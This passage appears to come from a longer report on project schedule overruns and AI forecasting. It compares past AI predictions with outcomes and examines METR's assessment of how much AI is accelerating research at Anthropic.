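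Whether Warp Speed missed its main target depends on how one reads it. Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) reported a promise of 300 million doses by January, of which the programme had shipped about 12.4 million by 30 December. But GAO describes the official goal as producing 300 million doses, with *initial* doses available by January 2021, and on that wording the programme met the only date it had set.

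The programme clearly missed some other targets. WGCU (2021) reported that on 10 November 2020, 17 days before Pfizer's first federal delivery deadline, the programme's officials did not know that the company was going to miss it. At the end of December, states had received 14 million doses, but only 2.1 million people had been injected. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the programme's chief scientific adviser admitted this was lower than they had hoped.

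Scaling up production caused more trouble than developing the vaccines. Manufacturers around the world wanted the same materials, and one US facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week. Parallel attempts improve the odds that something works, but they compete for the same supplies. The vaccines were ready earlier than outsiders had forecast, but deliveries ran later than planned.

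Working in parallel is less useful when each team makes a necessary part of the same machine, because the machine can't be finished until the last part arrives. ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, has this problem because its members make different components. In a presentation on the project's new schedule, Becoulet blamed late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. French regulators also briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

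When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected first operation around 2016. In 2016 they moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 they moved it to 2034. If they keep the latest date, first operation will have taken 2.8 times as long as planned in 2006. The length of the latest delay depends heavily on which milestone one chooses, as figures from ITER (2024) and Physics World show.

| ITER milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Overrun from 2016 if the new date holds |
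|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 2.0 |
| Fusion using deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 | about 1.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 1.2 |
| Fusion using deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 1.2 |

The first row compares two different milestones. In the 2016 plan, first operation was a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, after which assembly would resume. In the 2024 plan, it begins 27 months of research on a more complete reactor. A forecaster who looked only at first operation would therefore overstate the delay to the fusion experiments that ITER exists to perform. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), reported that work on the cooling, power and refrigeration systems was going well, but progress on those systems does not show whether the reactor itself will work.

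### Paying for speed

Money can buy speed when the work is familiar and builders normally do it at the pace that suits them. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, studied highway contracts that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. The state gave some of the work to the lowest bidder in the usual way. For other contracts it used "A+B" bidding, in which each contractor offers both a price and a number of days:

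score = price + (cost of a day's disruption × days)

The lowest score wins. Suppose the state values each day of disruption to drivers at $15,000. One firm bids $10 million and 200 days, which scores $13.0 million. Another bids $10.5 million and 140 days, which scores $12.6 million and wins despite the higher price. The winner has to pay for each day beyond its bid, which discourages firms from promising unrealistic dates.

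Lewis and Bajari compared otherwise similar contracts and found that those with time incentives finished 30–40% faster. Drivers gained more from the quicker work than the state paid extra for it. Using a statistical model of how firms bid, Lewis and Bajari estimated that switching every contract from the standard design to an efficient A+B design would bring a net benefit of $1.14 billion, or nearly 22% of the total contract value. An earlier version, Bajari and Lewis (2009), *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, put the gain from the best policy at 29%, or $1.52 billion. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the model, but the difference in speed comes from comparing actual contracts.

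In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari used daily records from Minnesota highway projects, including the hours that crews planned and actually worked, and found that contractors adjusted their effort to the incentives in their contracts. Ordinary roadworks apparently contain slack that a contractor will remove if delay becomes expensive enough.

This is the best evidence in this section that a particular feature speeds up projects, because it includes similar projects without that feature. But California did not assign the contracts at random. Officials may have chosen time incentives for jobs that were easier to speed up, and comparing similar contracts can adjust only for differences the researchers could observe. Highway crews also already know how to build a road, so more shifts or machines can shorten the job. Extra money may save much less time on a project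 that has to solve new problems.

The James Webb Space Telescope received far more money than planned and was still very late. Early estimates put its cost at $1 billion to $3.5 billion and its launch between 2007 and 2011, according to Space.com's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch*. In 2011 NASA reset the cost to $8.8 billion and the launch to October 2018, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012). By 2021 the estimated cost had reached about $9.7 billion, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021). The telescope launched on 25 December 2021.

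| When NASA set the date | Promised launch | Overrun at the actual launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2007–2011 | 1.9–2.8 |
| 2011 | October 2018 | about 1.4 |
| September 2017 | March–June 2019 | 2.4–2.8 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 1.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 1.1 |

Later launch dates were not always more reliable. The date NASA set in September 2017, after work on the spacecraft had taken longer than expected, was among the worst, although much of the telescope already existed. *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns* reported that NASA soon learned its main contractor needed another three months. GAO measured the 90-month delay from a planned launch in June 2014, which was itself at least two and a half years later than the first estimates.

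Extra money could not easily speed up the Webb telescope. It was going to operate about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no repair crew could reach it, so engineers had to find its faults on the ground. They tested large parts of a single telescope, and when they found a problem, other work often had to wait. NASA's 2018 schedule, for example, included 5.5 months to deal with a design fault in the sunshield, according to GAO. Much of the extra money NASA spent probably went to keeping specialists and facilities for longer because of the delays.

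### Why a list of early finishers proves little

The Human Genome Project and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous partly because they were fast. A list of such examples leaves out most of the projects that did not finish early, so it cannot show how often large projects finish early or that a feature shared by the early finishers made them fast.

Suppose that 102 of 200 projects used several competing teams, and that 12 of them finished early, compared with 8 of the other 98. The chance of finishing early would be about 12% with competing teams and 8% without them. That advantage is small, and it might disappear after allowing for other differences between the projects. Someone who studied only the 20 early finishers would find that 60% had competing teams, and might recommend the method without knowing that half of the 180 late projects had them too.

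The successful projects in this section also had several advantages at once. The Human Genome Project had better sequencing machines, planned increases in spending, several laboratories and a private competitor. Operation Warp Speed had about $13 billion in government commitments by the end of 2020, six candidate vaccines and a regulator that had explained how companies could speed up their work. Some companies also had data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Pfizer, which developed one of the first two authorised vaccines with BioNTech, sold doses to Warp Speed in advance but did not take its development funding. Pfizer's success therefore does not show how much that funding sped up vaccine development.

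Extra funding can also be a result of fast progress, because sponsors often give more money to work that is already going well. The genome project's managers, for example, expanded their plans in 1998 because recent results had made them more confident.

A better study would start with every project of a certain kind that began in a given period, including those later cancelled. Researchers would record each project's tools, number of competing teams and payment terms before anyone knew the result, then compare finishing times. Lewis and Bajari come closest, but only for highways. Improving tools, competing teams or heavy spending give an AI forecaster a reason to put somewhat more weight on early dates. Without a comparison group, though, the projects that finished early do not justify cutting a fixed percentage from an AI schedule, such as 20% because the genome project took about 20% less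 time than planned.

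## Comparing past AI forecasts with what happened

The evidence so far has come from other fields. People have also been predicting dates for AI since the 1950s, and several groups have recently scored AI predictions against results. Sorting these predictions by baseline explains much of the disagreement about AI's forecasting record.

### Builders' dates

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. The group met in the summer of 1956. Their goal was too vague to calculate an exact overrun, but computers could not hold a general conversation until more than 60 years later.

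In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so it took 3.9 times as long as they had predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which they still cannot do.

Self-driving cars came late too. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxis to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took about eight years, 1.6 times as long as Brin had forecast. In 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed that date.

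These cases are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often builders miss. The same is true of Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects missed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is somewhat better, because its anonymous editors also log predictions that came true or are still open. By September 2026 they had settled five of 11 predictions, four of them as misses. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies: Musk on AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code. The only success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

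Whether the fourth forecast counts as a miss depends on how the editors graded it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The editors marked this wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a fair test of his advice, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than people.

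A list of hits and misses also doesn't show how large each miss was. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He judged that it would have worked pretty well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

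Under Todd's rule, short promises take between one and three times as long as stated, a delay that is small in months but large as a ratio. Anthropic has made a longer promise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical post from an AI safety organisation, quotes the company's March 2025 submission to the White House. Anthropic expected AI that matched or exceeded Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. March 2027 is 24 months after the submission. If leaders' promises slip by up to a year whatever their length, the latest date is March 2028. If they take up to three times as long as stated, it is March 2031. Todd's rule can't settle which correction to use, because it comes from short promises.

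### Outsiders' forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in the subjects covered, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

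| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were accurate, all four outcomes would occur together about once in 32,000 tries. With the specialists' probabilities, they would occur together about once in 500. But the same improvement in language models raised all four results, so the four misses are closer to one large miss.

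The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. The solar modellers, by contrast, underestimated progress. Outsiders don't always underestimate technology, but they did underestimate AI in this period.

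The institute has since run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of forecasts by its 339 experts predicted far slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence would imply.

Some of the panel's forecasts became outdated almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. The apparent five-year error rests on very few problems. A comment on the post pointed out that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.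 Before that, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

The same happened with time horizons. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May the research organisation METR, which measures time horizons, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth expected over eight months had therefore appeared before the survey closed. The experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. In October, Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track, and going from six hours to eight takes less than half a doubling.

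The largest miss concerned mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round of a regular survey by AI Impacts, a research project, of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, it took 21 months instead of about 29 years, an overrun of 0.06.

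Other outsiders did only slightly better. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that for 2040 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Result |
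|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
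| A major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but he did not expect a score of 97% until 2030, so he calculates that AI progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast.

### Outsiders who came close

A different group forecast FrontierMath results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of that year.

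| Measure | Value when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
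| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks, though they underestimated hacking ability and predicted only half of the actual AI revenue. A group this optimistic could have been right about 2025 by luck, but its forecasts make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen that year's progress. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted no more accurately than those who expected it later.

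The FrontierMath forecast shows how quickly a prediction can become outdated. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The median rose to 40% once later answers took o3 into account.

AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions and judged them "just right" overall.

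Researchers' AI forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. Quoting either date alone as what researchers think leaves out this discrepancy.

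*Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. Readers objected that this misdescribed the survey question, and the organisers corrected it.

Strict definitions can make AI progress look slower than it is. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median prediction from 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035. The question requires an AI to find the proof independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish it, so anyone scoring the forecast has to separate AI's ability from the time journals take to publish.

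### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Some outsiders expected faster progress than almost anyone else. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its predicted gain on each measure with the actual gain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%.

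A pace converts into an overrun by dividing 1 by it, because work at half speed takes twice as long.

| Assessment | Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Equivalent overrun |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, averaging over types of prediction | 58–66% | 1.5–1.7 |
| February 2026, averaging over single predictions | 75% | 1.3 |
| July 2026 revision | about 75% | 1.3 |
| Todd, citing the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | 70–90% | 1.1–1.4 |

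The first two rows use the same data, so they differ only because of the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method, which makes their scenario look worse. The individual results also vary widely. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June as predicted.

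The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of the group's public forecast.

Events have run somewhat behind this scenario, but that is less of a forecasting failure than it sounds. Todd notes that the scenario described the mode, the single most likely course of events, and that its authors' median was later. When a few possible delays are very long, the median falls later than the mode, so events will usually run behind the mode even if the forecaster's probabilities are perfect.

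If the 65% pace had continued, the shift from automated coding to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that, by April 2026, progress in coding had been faster than they expected. They had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

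In February 2026 the group also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than its scenario predicted. Nine months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR estimate for Anthropic to conclude that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. METR put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate but said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, so the five-month figure is far from exact. Still, on the measure that matters most to the group, its assessment changed from progress being behind the scenario to being ahead of it.

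### How trend forecasts went wrong

Forecasts that extended a measured trend tended to be more accurate than forecasts based on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists could not beat a simple program that continued the current trend, or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple programs do well on such questions. So the result gives less support to trend forecasts of something changing as fast as AI.

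Forecasting AI by extending a trend also requires choosing which trend to extend. Todd's forecasts in early 2025 were too slow, mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether this would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over 20 months, they would grow about 7-fold on the old trend and 32-fold on the new one. The average of the two rates would give about 15-fold growth, less than half of what the faster trend would produce.

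For three of Todd's five scored forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave, and the other two results were much higher. His compromise was reasonable on the evidence he had, since Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies favoured using a long record over the latest few years. A forecaster who had followed that advice strictly would have been even further off. Farmer and Lafond's result holds on average across technologies, but AI was an exception in this period. The practical lesson is to widen the range when a trend has recently changed.

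Todd's second error was to treat percentage points as equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the share of problems solved, so it is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Doubling stops making sense near 100%, but forecasters can use the *log-odds* of the score instead:

log-odds = ln(share solved ÷ share not solved)

On this scale, the steps from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 20% and from 90% to 95% are all between 0.7 and 0.8. The next table applies both ways of counting to FrontierMath, where the best score reached 40.7% in 2025. It continues the 2025 gain at the same rate for another nine months, to September 2026.

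| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Equal percentage points | Equal log-odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

With the earlier starting score, the log-odds method comes close to the actual result, while the percentage-point method misses by 24 points. With o3's score, both methods fail badly. Although the two starting scores are only weeks apart, the choice between them mattered more than the choice of scale. The drift formula is also sensitive to its end points, and the problem is worse here because the record covers only one year.

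### Bio Anchors

The best-known trend forecast for AI went wrong through one input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, partly by comparison with the human brain. Then she estimated how fast AI companies' *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms, would grow. With a constant growth rate, the wait is

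years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that she got nearly all of the difficult parts right. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and she came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper. But she and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%.

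Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a paper that measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because companies can optimise for a simple, well-defined test more easily than they can optimise a whole human-level system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as the 2012 test.

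A simplified calculation shows the effect of each assumption most clearly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that, as of 2020, reaching human-level AI would take about a trillion times more effective compute.

| Assumed growth | Yearly multiple | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 68% a year | 4.7 | 18 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3 | 13 |
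| Measured growth in all inputs | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes most of the difference. The full models are more complicated, and Cotra's gave later dates than the first row implies. When John Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030 instead of 2043.

Nobody can yet score Cotra's date, because human-level AI by her definition has not arrived. But one input to her forecast proved wrong, which is a firmer finding than a change in expert opinion. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that vary. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Using ranges would have shown that a doubtful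 guess about algorithms could move the date by a decade. In 2022, Cotra brought her own forecast forward to 2040. She finished third of the 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025.

### What the scored questions leave out

Most of these scores come from benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. AI companies can probably improve more easily on tasks that are easy to score, so outsiders' errors in forecasting benchmarks may overstate their errors on messier milestones.

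Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But it is easy to forecast little change over 18 months, and in the 2022 tournament, assuming no change beat most people. Revenue was the exception. It grew 4.8 times in 2025, while forecasters who extrapolated expected it to grow two or three times.

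No one can score the long-range dates yet either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, whose median estimate gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, which the panel defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The definitions differ, but the dates have hardly moved in 13 years, despite the progress since the first survey.

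The panel's middle date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The panel put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-chance date is roughly 2057. The panel's near-term misses are a reason to move that date earlier, but they don't show by how much, because the institute found no relation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

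*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often judges found the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores on the same measure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

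On the log-odds scale, that rise is 3.3 in about 13 months, close to the 3.5 rise on FrontierMath during 2025. So AI's rapid improvement is not limited to tidy test questions. But much of the rise came from a single model, and the best agent still fell short on almost six in ten projects. The projects are also separate jobs with defined results, and completing them does not require coordinating with colleagues for months or deciding which work is worth doing.

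## Checking frontier AI research for the features of fast projects

Outsiders have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress in recent years. If lasting features of AI research explain this, their next forecasts may also be too slow.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Each builds models by *training*, which means adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network through a long computation on thousands of identical chips. Researchers usually test a new idea in small training runs before using it in a large one.

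### Repetition, rivals and spending

Much of this research is repetitive. Researchers try a change, keep it if the model scores better and drop it if not, which resembles the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in September that the company's researchers were running more experiments than before. But a large training run is less modular than a solar farm, because nobody can use a tenth of a finished model. Small runs can also be misleading. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that some improvements appear only at a larger scale, where tests are expensive.

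Tests are quick and cheap when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a program or a sum, but judging open-ended research takes far more effort. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a trial in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original researchers then had to judge whether the results were good enough to publish. Epoch AI found that AI progress clearly accelerated on several measures, starting around the 2024 release of models that reason step by step, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks with hard-to-check answers.

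Several companies work in parallel, so a setback at one need not delay a milestone that any company's system could meet. But they all train large neural networks with ever more computation, so if that approach stalled, they would probably stall together. They also compete for the same chips.

Companies can increase spending quickly as long as they can get chips and electricity. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, at the prices outside customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. A year of monthly doublings would take such a bill to about $94 million a day, so this growth must slow soon. Agent use is also an input to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to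 grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better AI model can help researchers build the next one by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. By contrast, better sequencing machines sped up the Human Genome Project, but the finished genome did not improve the machines.

The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

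METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The table draws on Lorica and on EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

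| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

METR acknowledged that Anthropic's historically slow growth could have raised its estimate. A company catching up with its rivals speeds up without moving the frontier, so forecasts of the best AI from any company should probably start nearer to 1.4 than to 2. Models may also have become overfitted to the test questions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that the unreleased models make this explanation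 hard to defend.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's role. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

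METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation, but experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, the faster pace depends on a growing supply of chips as well as on better models.

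Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers can examine the benchmark estimates, but must rely on METR's judgement for AI's 80% share. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One reason to give its judgement some weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

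### How much faster researchers work

Measurements of individual workers vary even more widely. In a trial comparing developers' work with and without AI, METR found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR (2026) considers this too low, because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

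When METR (2026) surveyed workers instead, the median answers were that AI raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. People may exaggerate such gains. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. It criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

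Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that if the new code is as useful as the old, coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader of Kwa's post replied that faster coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

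| Measure | Speed-up or gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trial | 1.04–1.2 | keen AI users stayed away |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4–2 | self-reported |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code | above 2 | extra code may be worth less |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | self-reported |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | up to 12 | answered with little deliberation |

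Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, approached the question from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers must work if AI has doubled the overall pace:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If both contributed equally before and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
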